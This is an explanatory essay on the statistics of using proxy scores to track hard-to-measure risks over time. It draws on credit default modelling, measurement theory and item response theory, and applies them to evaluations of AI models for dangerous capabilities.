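# When an observable proxy validly tracks a hard-to-measure risk over time

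## What does it mean for a score to track a risk over time?

A proxy is an observable number or grade that people use in place of a quantity they cannot observe. Proxies are common where a decision depends on a risk whose effects appear late, rarely or never. For example, doctors monitor blood pressure to judge a patient's risk of stroke before one happens. Anyone who follows a proxy over time assumes that when the proxy changes, the risk has changed with it.

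A bank that makes a ten-year loan wants to know how likely the borrower is to default before the loan ends. It can never observe this probability, because even when the loan ends it sees only whether the borrower defaulted. However, it can estimate the chance of default over the next twelve months, and a year later it can check a batch of these estimates against the defaults that occurred. So the bank monitors the one-year estimate, as the accounting standard IFRS 9 allows under certain conditions, and assumes that a rise in it means a rise in the risk over the whole loan.

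The bank will eventually see which of its loans went bad, but an evaluator of artificial intelligence (AI) models has no date by which the outcome will be known. Suppose the question is whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Testing this directly would be dangerous, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that even studying the question could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often use "benign proxy tasks", which measure how much a model helps with similar but harmless work, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

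### Risk, score and mapping

Let R be the risk we want to know and S the proxy, or score. The mapping gₜ(s) gives the expected risk at date t among cases with score s. It includes the date because the same score can correspond to different levels of risk at different dates. A change in this mapping over time is called drift.

For the bank, R is the lifetime probability of default (lifetime PD) and S is the 12-month PD. Both depend on the hazard rate, the rate of default at a given moment among loans that have not yet defaulted. If h₁ is the hazard for the first year, h₂ for the second and so on, a ten-year loan survives with probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h₁₀), and the lifetime PD is one minus that product. The 12-month PD determines only the first of the ten factors. The IFRS Foundation's *Use of changes in the risk of a default occurring* (2015), a staff paper, reproduces an example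 of a ten-year loan with a 12-month PD of 0.5%. If the hazard stayed at 0.5% every year, the lifetime PD would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%.

For the evaluator, R is hazardous capability, the ability of an AI system to carry out, or help a person carry out, seriously harmful acts. It is a latent variable, which means that people can't observe it directly and instead infer it from its observable effects. Researchers often make it concrete as uplift, which is how much an AI model improves a person's success at a task compared with the tools they would otherwise have.

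Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, explicitly mapped test results to risk for one such case. They showed cybersecurity experts a series of hacking exercises from the Cybench test. For each exercise, they asked how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware if that exercise were the hardest one its AI model could solve. The experts started from a baseline of 25% for a group with no model, and estimated 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve nearly all the exercises. This mapping came from the judgement of a handful of people, who disagreed widely, whereas a bank would fit its mapping to records of past loans. Murray and colleagues also describe capabilities as "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk", and their full scenario includes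 the number of attackers, how often they try and the damage each attack does.

### Four claims

Saying that a score tracks a risk can mean any of four things: the score ranks cases correctly at one date, it moves in the same direction as the risk, it moves by a proportionate amount, or it crosses a threshold when the risk does. A score can do one of these without doing the others.

A score **ranks** risk correctly if, of two cases scored on the same date, the one with the worse score carries the greater risk. FICO, the company behind the best-known consumer credit score in the United States, says that a pool of borrowers at 760 will repay at a higher rate than a pool at 700 "at that same point in time", but it does not intend the score as a fixed estimate of anyone's risk. In a hypothetical example from FICO, ten borrowers repay for each one who does not at a score of 660, and three at a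 score of 620, so the default rates are about 9% and 25%. A correct ranking is enough for a lender who has 200 applicants and money for 100 loans, or for an evaluator who has time to examine only two of five models closely.

A score can rank risks correctly at every date without showing how risk changes between dates. Demyanyk (2010), in *Your Credit Score Is a Ranking, Not a Score*, compared subprime mortgages from 2005, 2006 and 2007 by how many borrowers had fallen seriously behind within a year. Among each year's loans, borrowers with higher scores fell behind much less often. But borrowers from 2007 with scores above 700 fell behind as often as borrowers from 2005 with scores between 500 and 600.

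A score tracks the **direction** of a risk if, when the score of one case rises, the risk of that same case rises too. This differs from ranking, which compares different cases, and neither property implies the other. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* gives the example of typists. Some people type both quickly and accurately, so across a group the faster typists may well make fewer errors. Yet any one typist will tend to make more errors on the days when they type faster. An employer could therefore find accurate typists by hiring fast ones, but would be wrong to expect fewer errors from a typist who is working unusually fast. This mismatch between differences across people and changes within one person is called nonergodicity, and according to *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, speed and accuracy often show it.

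Knowing whether a risk has risen or fallen, even without knowing by how much, is enough to decide whether to investigate further. A bank can ask for updated accounts when a borrower's credit score worsens, and an evaluator can order a longer test when a new model's risk score is higher than the last one's.

**Proportion** means that the change in risk is a fixed multiple of the change in score, R₁ − R₀ = k(S₁ − S₀), with the same k across the whole scale. Decisions about amounts need this, or at least a known curve relating score to risk. In the IFRS Foundation's example, a bank has lent 1,000,000 and expects to lose 25% of it in a default. It puts the probability of default over the coming year at 0.5%, so it sets aside 0.5% × 25% × 1,000,000 = 1,250. If the true probability were twice as high, the right sum would be twice as large.

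Early thermometers show how a measure can give the right direction but the wrong amount. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, compares the readings of mercury, alcohol and water thermometers. All three read 0 at one end and 100 at the other, and they rise together in between. But as the mercury thermometer rises from 0 to 25, the water thermometer rises only to 5, and over the mercury thermometer's last 25 degrees, the water thermometer rises 43. At most one of them can be showing proportionate amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* makes the usual distinction between ordinal scales, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which represent only order, and interval scales, such as Celsius, on which equal gaps represent equal differences in the thing measured. A score that is only ordinal can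 support claims about ranking and, if the order also holds between dates, about direction, but it can't support claims about proportion.

Medical researchers have disagreed about whether a measure of change must get the amount right. The COSMIN group, which sets standards for studies of health questionnaires, holds that a questionnaire detects change properly only if it shows the true amount of change. Angst (2011), in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, objected that outcomes like pain have no outside standard of true change, and that clinicians simply want the instrument that picks up change best. COSMIN's Mokkink and colleagues replied that if doctors expect a treatment to have a moderate effect, and three instruments show effects of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15 (the average change divided by the spread of scores at the start), the instrument showing 0.4 is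 the one to trust, since the one showing 0.8 probably registers change in patients who have not changed. That seems right where amounts matter, but it depends on knowing beforehand how large the effect ought to be, which is close to Angst's objection.

A score tracks a **threshold** if it reaches some value s* exactly when the risk reaches some level r*. How the score moves above or below s* doesn't matter. Rules that trigger an action depend on this claim, such as when a bank moves a loan into a category with a larger allowance, or an AI developer adds safeguards before release. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under a stricter safety level. Its tests had not shown definitively that the model had reached the relevant capability threshold, but the company could not rule out that further tests would. A score that correctly tracks the direction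 of a risk can still miss the threshold, for example by reaching s* a year after the risk reaches r*.

If the same increasing function related the risk to the score for every case at every date, and the score left nothing out, the score would rank cases correctly, move in the same direction as the risk, and have a fixed threshold that matched a fixed level of risk. If that function were also a straight line, changes in the score would be proportional to changes in the risk. In practice, the function shifts and scores leave things out, and a little algebra separates these two problems.

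### Movement, drift and residual

The risk of a case at date t is

R = gₜ(S) + e,

where e, the residual, is the amount by which the risk of this case differs from the average for its score. Subtract the earlier date from the later one, then add and take away g₁(S₀), the risk that the old score would carry under the new mapping:

R₁ − R₀ = [g₁(S₁) − g₁(S₀)] + [g₁(S₀) − g₀(S₀)] + [e₁ − e₀].

The left bracket is movement along the mapping, the part of the change in risk that comes from the change in score. The middle bracket is drift, the change in risk for a case whose score has not changed. The last is the change in the part of the risk that the score does not capture.

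For example, a score on which higher means riskier might carry 0.1% of risk per point at first and 0.15% later. If a case's score falls from 40 to 30 and its residual stays at zero, its risk rises from 40 × 0.1% = 4% to 30 × 0.15% = 4.5%, even though its score has improved by a quarter. Movement contributes (30 − 40) × 0.15% = −1.5 percentage points and drift contributes 40 × (0.15% − 0.1%) = +2.0, for a net change of +0.5.

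As long as the later mapping slopes upward, movement has the same sign as the change in score. The score therefore gives the right direction when movement outweighs the combined effect of drift and the change in residual, or when, by luck, that combined effect pushes the same way. In the example, the new mapping puts the old risk of 4% at a score of about 26.7, so the score would have had to fall by more than 13 points before the risk fell at all. A rule that acted at a threshold score of 40, because 40 had meant a 4% risk, would also have failed, since it would have stopped acting on this case just as its risk passed 4%.

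Drift is shared by all cases with the same score, while a residual is specific to one case. A recession that makes every borrower with a given score riskier raises the average risk at that score, so it counts as drift. One borrower's divorce, if it leaves no mark in the credit file, changes only that borrower's residual. Because gₜ is defined as the average risk at each score, the residuals largely cancel across a portfolio of ten thousand loans, and the bank can concentrate on drift. An evaluator with a single new model can't average residuals this way. If that model is unusually good or bad at the harmless test for its level of hazardous capability, the full error remains in the evaluator's estimate.

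The split between movement and drift also depends on an arbitrary choice. If we instead measured movement along the old mapping and drift at the new score, movement in the example would be −1.0 and drift +1.5, with the same total of +0.5. The same choice arises in the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a standard method in economics for dividing a gap between two groups into a part due to their characteristics and a part due to how those characteristics affect the outcome. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think (2021)* treats the two versions as two assumptions about which factor changed first, and traces the difference to an interaction term. Here the interaction is the change in slope times the change in score, 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5.

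The choice of mapping can change the sign of a component as well as its size. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied intensive-care patients with raised heart rates, among whom men died in hospital 3.5 percentage points more often than women. Differences in the patients' measurements on admission accounted for +2.1 points of the gap under the mapping for women and −0.7 under the mapping for men, although the negative figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With a single score and a mapping that slopes upward at both dates, movement cannot change sign in this way, though drift can if the two mappings cross. The formula above measures movement along the later mapping so that drift is the change in risk that someone watching only the score would miss if the score stayed still.

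In lending, a higher credit score indicates lower risk, so the mapping from score to risk slopes downward. Demyanyk cites figures from the scoring company VantageScore Solutions showing that lenders with a cut-off of 750 in 2003 expected 0.8% of their loans to default. Between 2006 and 2008, the same cut-off would have given them 1.6%, and they would have had to raise it to 810 to return to 0.8%. If we treat the cut-off as the score, keeping it at 750 means zero movement, so the whole rise of 0.8 percentage points is drift. Raising it to 810 adds a movement of −0.8 percentage points, which cancels the drift.

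VantageScore could quantify this because loan records show who repaid. Without such records, the formula still holds, but only S₀ and S₁ can be observed. Chang calls this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement, and NYU's slides describe it for temperature. Inferring an unobserved quantity from an observed one requires a law that connects them, but testing that law directly requires already knowing both quantities. The bank faces this problem only while its loans are still running, whereas the evaluator faces it for every model and has to defend both the old and new mappings with indirect evidence.

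## When does a higher score mean a higher risk?

If the mapping g from score to risk stays fixed and a case's residual doesn't change, its risk changes only by the movement term, g(S₁) − g(S₀). A higher score then means a higher risk as long as g rises at every step of the scale. A positive correlation between score and risk, which people often offer as evidence of this, isn't enough to show it. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so risk can tend to rise across the whole range of scores and still fall between two particular scores.

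Suppose scores of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common among a bank's borrowers and carry default risks of 1%, 5% and 4%. The correlation between score and risk is about 0.72, and the best-fitting straight line rises by 1.5 percentage points per step. Yet a borrower who moves from 2 to 3 has become safer. Small samples can produce the same pattern by chance. For example, S&P's corporate default rates did not follow the order of the rating grades in either 2016 or 2017, according to *Predicting credit default probabilities using Bayesian Statistics and Monte-Carlo Simulations* (2021).

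A bank usually has records of individual defaults rather than known risks, and the correlation between scores and defaults is even less informative. If we count a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, the correlation in the example drops to about 0.07, because most borrowers repay whatever their score. It would still be only about 0.09 if the risk rose at every step, from 1% to 4% to 5%.

### The monotone likelihood ratio

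Suppose there are 3,000 of these borrowers, 1,000 with each score. Of the 100 who default, 10 have a score of 1, 50 have a score of 2 and 40 have a score of 3. The likelihood ratio of a score is the share of defaulters who have that score, divided by the share of other borrowers who have it.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of defaulters | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Share of other borrowers | 34.1% | 32.8% | 33.1% |
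| Likelihood ratio | 0.29 | 1.53 | 1.21 |
| Risk if 3.3% of all borrowers default | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Risk if 20% of all borrowers default | 6.8% | 27.6% | 23.2% |

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of default after seeing a score are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Two lenders who disagree about how common default is will therefore assign different risks to each score but agree on which score is riskiest. *The art of probability-of-default curve calibration* (2012) uses the likelihood ratio because it does not depend on the overall default rate.

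Defaulters in this example tend to have higher scores. About 90% of them score at least 2, compared with 66% of other borrowers, and 40% of them score 3, compared with 33%. But a higher score doesn't always indicate a riskier borrower here, so someone who sees only the scores can't assume that a borrower with a higher score is riskier.

A higher score can indicate a lower hidden quantity even when the score is just that quantity plus random noise. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a venture whose profit is the manager's effort, between 0 and 0.9, plus luck, which is either 0 or 1. More effort raises profit whatever the luck. But a profit of 1.0 means the manager had good luck and made no effort, while a profit of 0.1 means an effort of 0.1. An owner who tied pay to profit would therefore sometimes pay a manager more after a period of lower effort.

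Milgrom also found the condition that rules this out. A score has a **monotone likelihood ratio** if, for any two levels of risk, the probability of a score at the higher level divided by its probability at the lower level rises as the score rises. He proved that this holds exactly when a higher score is worse news whatever one believed beforehand, provided one had some doubt. "Worse news" means that the higher score makes it less likely that the risk lies below any given level, so the expected risk also rises. Milgrom called such a signal "more favorable" because he wrote about quantities such as effort and quality, where more is better.

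The words "any two levels" matter when risk has more than two levels. Suppose a case may carry a risk of 1%, 5% or 20%, and a warning light comes on for 20% of the 1% cases, 60% of the 5% cases and 30% of the 20% cases. An observer who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5% starts from an average of 3%, and should raise this to 4% if the light comes on. An observer who thinks it is equally likely to be 5% or 20% starts from 12.5%, and should lower this to 10%. Both reason correctly, but they revise their estimates in opposite directions. More data on how often the light comes on would not settle their disagreement, because it results from their different starting beliefs.

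Milgrom lists several common families of distributions that meet the condition, including normal distributions that differ only in their mean. Normal distributions that also differ in spread can fail it. Suppose defaulters' scores centre on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and other borrowers' scores centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The risk of default then rises with the score up to about 1.33 and falls above that, because very high scores, like very low ones, come mostly from the other borrowers, whose scores are more spread out.

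Most lenders use a cut-off score and turn away everyone on the wrong side of it. In *Remarks on the monotonicity of default probabilities*, Tasche (2002) proved that cut-offs are the best possible use of a score exactly when the risk of default moves in one direction along the scale. In the table, a lender who turns away borrowers with a score of 3 avoids 40% of defaulters and loses 33.1% of good customers. Turning away only those with a score of 2 would avoid more defaulters (50%) and lose fewer good customers (32.8%).

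Tasche's result also gives lenders a visual check. They can plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of defaulters they would avoid against the share of good customers they would lose at each cut-off. The slope at each point is the likelihood ratio of the score at that cut-off, so the curve should get steadily flatter. If it gets steeper anywhere, the score ranks risk incorrectly there. With only two outcomes, a lender can fix this by re-ranking the scores by their likelihood ratios. However, *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* warns that the condition is hard to verify in practice, and treats a visible failure as a reason to question the score.

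### Adding up test answers

An AI evaluator can't plot such a curve, because there are no records of which AI models caused harm. But many evaluations add up correct answers to get a score, and a theorem from item response theory applies to such totals. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that place the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale.

The theorem applies to questions that test-takers either pass or fail. It assumes that every question draws on the same latent ability, and that a more able test-taker is at least as likely to pass each question as a less able one. It also assumes local independence: among test-takers of equal ability, passing one question doesn't change the chance of passing another. Grayson (1988), in *Two-group classification in latent trait theory*, showed that under these assumptions the number of correct answers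 has a monotone likelihood ratio, so a higher total indicates a higher ability. Ünlü (2007), in *A Note on Monotone Likelihood Ratio of the Total Score Variable*, credits the result to Ghurye and Wallace (1959) and replaces a flawed 1994 proof with a short one.

A test with two questions shows why this works. Let x and y be the odds that a test-taker of a certain ability passes each question. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 then occur in the proportions 1 : (x + y) : xy. The probability of a total of 1 divided by that of 0 is x + y, and the probability of 2 divided by that of 1 is xy/(x + y), which equals 1/(1/x + 1/y). Both ratios grow if x or y grows. A more able test-taker has higher odds on both questions, so each additional mark is relatively more probable for them. This holds even if the questions differ in difficulty by an unknown amount.

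This orders ability rather than risk. If risk never falls as ability rises, the same order holds for risk, and Grayson showed that a cut-off on the total score is then the best rule for sorting test-takers into risky and safe groups.

AI tests often violate the assumptions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined 66 models' answers to 567 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. On some questions, models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models. A wrong answer key or an ambiguous question can cause this. Total scores may still rank the models correctly if there are only a few such questions, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

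The assumption of a single ability fails more seriously. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran up to 192 models through eight safety tests and looked for the latent abilities behind their answers. One ability accounted for 47% of the differences between models, and three accounted for 77%. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in two of the tests did much worse on another test that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (the correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77). A model could therefore raise its total score across the eight tests by refusing more or by refusing less, depending on how many questions of each kind the total contained.

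The same problem can arise with hazardous capability. Suppose a test has ten questions on biological facts and ten on planning laboratory work. One model scores 10 on facts and 2 on planning, for a total of 12, and another scores 4 and 7, for a total of 11. If a would-be attacker can look up the facts but needs help with the planning, the second model is more dangerous despite its lower total.

When questions are marked in several grades, a higher total can also mean a lower chance of above-average ability, even if the questions all depend on a single ability. Hemker, Sijtsma and colleagues (1997), in *Stochastic ordering using the latent trait and the sum score*, constructed a test of two questions, each worth 0 to 3 marks. Among test-takers with a total of 2, 53.6% had above-average ability, compared with 46.4% of those with a total of 3.

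The reversal comes from the thresholds they chose. The first question is almost all-or-nothing. A test-taker of average ability has a 49% chance of no marks and a 49% chance of all three. On the second, the same person is equally likely to get 0, 1 or 2 marks and very rarely gets 3. So a total of 3 nearly always means no marks on the second question and full marks on the first, which requires clearing what amounts to a single hurdle. A total of 2 nearly always means no marks on the first question and 2 on the second, which requires clearing two separate hurdles, one of which takes more than average ability.

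Hemker and colleagues compared models for graded questions and found that only the partial credit model and its special cases always keep the order. In that model, the choice between any two neighbouring marks depends on ability in the same way, and equally steeply, for every question. They note that their counterexamples rely on extreme thresholds, and that totals keep the order in many realistic cases. They advise checking the order in the fitted model before relying on a cut-off, which seems sensible for anyone who adds up marks given against a rubric.

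### Merging scores into bands

Banks and evaluators often group scores into bands such as low, medium and high. If the original score has a monotone likelihood ratio, banding preserves the order. Milgrom proved that a score known only to lie in a higher interval still indicates a higher risk than one known only to lie in a lower interval, even if the two intervals partly overlap. Banding can also correct for neighboring scores that are out of order. If the bank in the earlier example merged scores 2 and 3, its two remaining grades would have risks of 1% and 4.5%, in the right order.

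The drawback of grouping scores into bands is that it hides changes within a band. Suppose scores run from 1 to 9, all equally common, the risk in percent equals the score, and the bands are 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. The average risks in the bands are 2%, 5% and 8%. A case that goes from 4 to 6 gains two percentage points of risk but stays in the same band. A case that goes from 3 to 4 gains only one point, but its change of band makes the risk appear to rise from 2% to 5%. Anyone who acts only on changes of band will ignore the larger increase and respond to the smaller one as if it were three times its true size.

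Narrower bands hide fewer differences between scores, but they make it more likely that random error will put a case in the wrong band. Keeping the underlying score alongside the band avoids this trade-off for people who are allowed to see both.

### Proxies for proxies

An evaluator may use a written test to predict how well a model would do on laboratory tasks, which are themselves a proxy for harm. Even if the written test correlates with the laboratory tasks, and the laboratory tasks correlate with harm, the written test may not correlate with harm.

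If the two correlations in such a chain are a and b, the correlation from end to end can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The lower limit is positive only if a²b² > (1 − a²)(1 − b²), which simplifies to a² + b² > 1. Two correlations of 0.7 don't quite meet this condition, because 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. The end-to-end correlation can then be as low as 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02.

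We can picture each quantity as an arrow, and the correlation between two quantities as the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.7 is an angle of about 45.6 degrees. Two such angles that open in the same direction add up to 91.1 degrees, slightly more than a right angle, so the correlation between the outer two arrows is negative.

Such cases occur in real data. Good Morning America describes an analysis of New York Yankees batting records by Langford, Schwertman and Owens. Players with more triples tended to have more hits, and players with more hits tended to have more home runs, but players with more triples did not tend to have more home runs. This is plausibly because both fast players and strong players get hits. *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* gives a numerical example with three variables, in which two pairs have correlations of 0.68 and 0.70 but the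 third pair has a correlation of −0.05, about the lowest possible given the other two.

For the ordinary case, *When is correlation transitive?* shows that if the arrows point in random directions apart from the two known correlations, a and b, the expected correlation from end to end is ab. This is positive whenever both correlations are positive, but it shrinks quickly as links are added. Two correlations of 0.7 give an expected 0.49, and a third of the same strength lowers it to 0.34. A commenter on the essay points out that the reason for the correlations matters more than their size. If two unrelated causes both affect the middle quantity, each can correlate with it at 0.7 and have no connection with the other.

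An evaluator can therefore usefully ask whether the written test reflects harm only through what the laboratory tasks measure. If it does, and both links have a monotone likelihood ratio, then the whole chain has one too, and a higher written score means a higher risk however weak the correlations are. This condition may fail if models pass the written test by recalling facts and pass the laboratory tasks through both recall and practical skill, but only practical skill leads to harm. A higher written score may then not mean a higher risk.

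### Which change was larger?

If a score is only ordinal, it can't be used to tell which of two models improved more. Suppose one model's score rises from 1 to 4 and another's rises from 4 to 6. The first model gains more, at 3 points against 2. Squaring the scores keeps them in the same order, but the gains are then from 1 to 16 and from 16 to 36, so the second model gains more, at 20 points against 15. An ordinal score gives only the order, which is the same on both scales, so there is no basis for preferring one scale to the other.

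The order of scores is enough to compare the sizes of two changes only when one change covers the whole range of the other. For example, a rise from 1 to 6 is at least as large as a rise from 4 to 6 on any scale that keeps the order. Other comparisons need an interval scale. The same limit applies to a group's average change, because it depends on the size of each person's change.

On a test, the gaps between scores depend on which questions the author included. Lord (1952) showed in *A Theory of Test Scores* that the relation between a score and the underlying ability depends on how difficult the questions are and how they correlate with one another. On a test with 10 easy questions, 80 medium ones and 10 hard ones, a model that learns to solve the medium questions gains 80 points, and one that goes on to master the hard questions gains another 10. If the test had 10 medium questions and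 80 hard ones instead, the same two advances would add 10 points and then 80. A chart of scores over time could therefore show progress speeding up or slowing down because of how the author chose the questions.

Item response theory offers an interval scale of ability, on which equal steps multiply the odds of passing a given question by the same factor. But equal steps in ability needn't add equal amounts of risk. A bank that has fitted the curve from score to default risk can read the added risk from that curve. An evaluator without such a curve would need something like the expert estimates that Murray and colleagues collected for cyberattacks.

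### Noise in a change

The discussion so far has left out chance, but the same borrower or model may get different scores on two occasions even if what the score is meant to measure has not changed. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, identify this theory as the unstated assumption behind most AI evaluations. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores.

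A reliable score can give an unreliable change. Suppose scores have the same variance σ² and the same reliability ρ at two dates, the errors at the two dates are unrelated, and the correlation between the scores is c. The variance of the change is 2σ²(1 − c). The errors contribute 2σ²(1 − ρ) of this, which leaves 2σ²(ρ − c) for true changes. So

reliability of the change = (ρ − c) / (1 − c).

With a reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8 between dates, error makes up 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 of the variance in the changes, though only a tenth of the variance in the scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes what the two share, which is mostly the case's true score. The errors at the two dates are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If cases truly changed a lot relative to one another, so that the correlation between dates were 0.5, the reliability of the change would be 0.8.

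This figure describes how well the test separates cases that changed more from cases that changed less. It can be zero for a test that works well. If every borrower's true score rose by exactly 5 points, the true changes would have no variance, so the formula would give zero. The average measured change across thousands of borrowers would still be very close to 5 points.

To judge a single case, one needs to know how large a change error alone could produce. The standard deviation of the error in one score is σ√(1 − ρ), or 0.316σ when the reliability is 0.9. The difference between two scores contains two such errors, so its standard deviation is √2 times larger, at 0.447σ. If the errors are normally distributed, 95% of unchanged cases will show a difference of less than 1.96 times this:

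smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × σ√(1 − ρ) ≈ 0.88σ.

On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a single case therefore has to move by almost 9 points before the change can be distinguished from error at this standard. If the correlation is 0.8, as before, and the average score stays the same, only about one case in six would move that far in either direction, and many true changes would go unnoticed.

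The multiplier of 1.96 is a convention, and evaluators can choose a lower one if missing a real change would have serious consequences. An evaluator who investigates every rise of more than 0.45σ will investigate about 16% of the models whose true scores have not changed. That may be acceptable if an investigation takes few resources and the possible harm is severe.

Averaging four independent measurements at each date halves the standard deviation of the error, which lowers the smallest detectable change to 0.44σ. But this only works for errors that vary from one run to the next. Jo and Wilson argue that the error in testing AI models is not purely random, because the models' answers shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding text. Running the same wording four times leaves the effect of that wording in place. The effect cancels when the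 evaluator subtracts an old model's score from a new model's, as long as it is the same for both. But if the new model happens to respond better to the wording, the difference will look like a gain in ability.

On a short test, chance alone can hide large differences. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 40 questions. The standard deviation of its percentage score is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or 7.9 percentage points, and the smallest detectable change is about 22 points, or nine questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make a similar allowance in their method for checking whether a company has silently replaced the model behind its service. They retest the model with 40 questions and report a change only if its estimated ability has shifted by more than a test of that length can detect.

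Measurement error also makes scores likely to fall at the next measurement when cases were selected for their high scores. If a borrower scores two standard deviations above the average on a test with a reliability of 0.9, the best estimate of the true score is 1.8 standard deviations above, because part of the score is probably measurement error. The next score will be 0.2 standard deviations lower on average, even if the borrower's risk hasn't changed. A bank that watched only its highest-scoring borrowers could mistake this fall for an improvement.

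### Ceilings

Near a test's maximum score, even large gains in ability produce small gains in score. Item response models usually measure ability in logits, where the logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If all the questions are equally difficult and separate strong from weak test-takers equally well, a gain of one logit multiplies the odds of passing each question by about 2.72. For a test-taker who starts at 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 2.72 and the score rises 23 percentage points, to 73%. For one who starts at 95%, the odds rise from 19 to 51.6, but the score rises only 3 points, to 98%.

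Random error also shrinks near the top, but by less than the gains do. On a test of 100 questions, the rise from 50% to 73% is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, so it would be easy to detect. The rise from 95% to 98% is only 1.2 times the standard deviation, which chance could easily produce. To detect the second rise as clearly as the first, the evaluator would need more than 800 questions of the same kind.

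Near the ceiling, a more able model still scores higher on average, but the difference is too small to see. If a biology test has saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to separate stronger from weaker models, an evaluator may record almost no change while hazardous capability continues to grow. Floors have the same effect. A model that rises by one logit from 2% reaches only about 5%, so a test that is too hard can hide the early stages of a dangerous ability.

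Converting the scores back into logits undoes the compression, but it also stretches the errors. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer moves a model from 0 to 0.04 logits if it started at 50%, and from 3.9 to 4.6 if it started at 98%. At 100% the logit is infinite, so any estimate requires further assumptions. Wrong answer keys add further error. If two of the 100 keys are wrong, a model that knows every answer will score about 98%, and one that scores 100% has probably matched the mistakes.

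Harder questions are a better remedy. In the model that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, the information a question provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing it. A question that a model passes half the time is more than five times as informative as one it passes 95% of the time. But test makers have to keep adding such questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, yet *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found that a substantial proportion of its questions were already very easy for 72 models released after June 2024. And when test makers replace the questions, a score of 60% on the new test doesn't mean the same thing as 60% on the old one.

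## What must stay the same for scores from different dates to be compared?

The relationship between score and risk can change even when the test stays the same. Psychologists have defined a condition that distinguishes a change in the people tested from a change in how the test measures them. They developed it to compare groups, such as men and women, but it applies equally to scores from different dates.

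Write θ for the latent value behind a score, such as ability or creditworthiness, and t for the date. A score has **measurement invariance** over time if

P(S ≤ s | θ, t) = P(S ≤ s | θ) for every s, θ and t.

In other words, someone who already knew θ would learn nothing more from the date about the likely score. In *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, Meredith (1993) states the condition for any characteristic that divides a population and credits the definition to Mellenbergh (1989).

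The mapping from scores to risk can drift even when measurement invariance holds. Invariance concerns the scores expected at a given θ, while the mapping gives the risk at a given score. In the earlier table of 3,000 borrowers, a score of 3 meant a much higher risk when default was more common, although defaulters were no more likely to have that score. The mapping also shifts if the risk at a given θ changes. For example, an AI model's skill at planning laboratory work could stay the same while cheaper equipment increases the harm it enables. If a score reflects risk only through θ, the mapping stays fixed when scores arise from θ in the same way, each value of θ is as common as before, and the risk at each value is unchanged.

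### Levels of invariance

Researchers usually test invariance on several questions at once. They model the score on question j as

xⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼθ + εⱼ,

where the intercept τⱼ is the expected score when θ is zero, the loading λⱼ is the rise in score per unit of θ, and εⱼ is random error. They then check how much of this model stays the same between dates. Van de Velde, Weijters and Levecque (2026), in *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS*, describe four levels, each of which includes the ones above it in this table.

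| Level | What stays the same | What one can then compare between dates |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which latent quantity | The kind of thing the test measures, but no amounts |
| Metric | Loadings | How strongly θ relates to other quantities |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average θ |
| Residual | The variance of the random errors | How often cases with the same θ cross a cut-off |

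Equal loadings also let a bank compare two borrowers' changes in score, even when an intercept shifts by the same amount for everyone. If the intercept rises by 3, both changes will be 3 points too high, but the difference between them will be right. The bank could therefore still tell which borrower had deteriorated more, though not whether either had deteriorated at all.

Average levels need equal intercepts. Suppose a question has a loading of 2 and the average θ is 5 at both dates, but the intercept rises from 10 to 13:

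Date 0: 10 + 2 × 5 = 20

Date 1: 13 + 2 × 5 = 23

An analyst who used the old intercept would solve 10 + 2θ = 23 and conclude that the average θ had risen from 5 to 6.5. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, shifts the other way as a measure of capability, because developers need less of it over time to reach the same capability.

Meredith argues that the errors matter too, because if they vary more in one group of applicants than in another, equally qualified people have different chances of selection. The spread of the errors also affects how often an alarm goes off. Suppose a case has a true score of 40 and the alarm goes off at 50. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the alarm goes off 2.3% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10, it goes off 15.9% of the time, although the case is no more dangerous.

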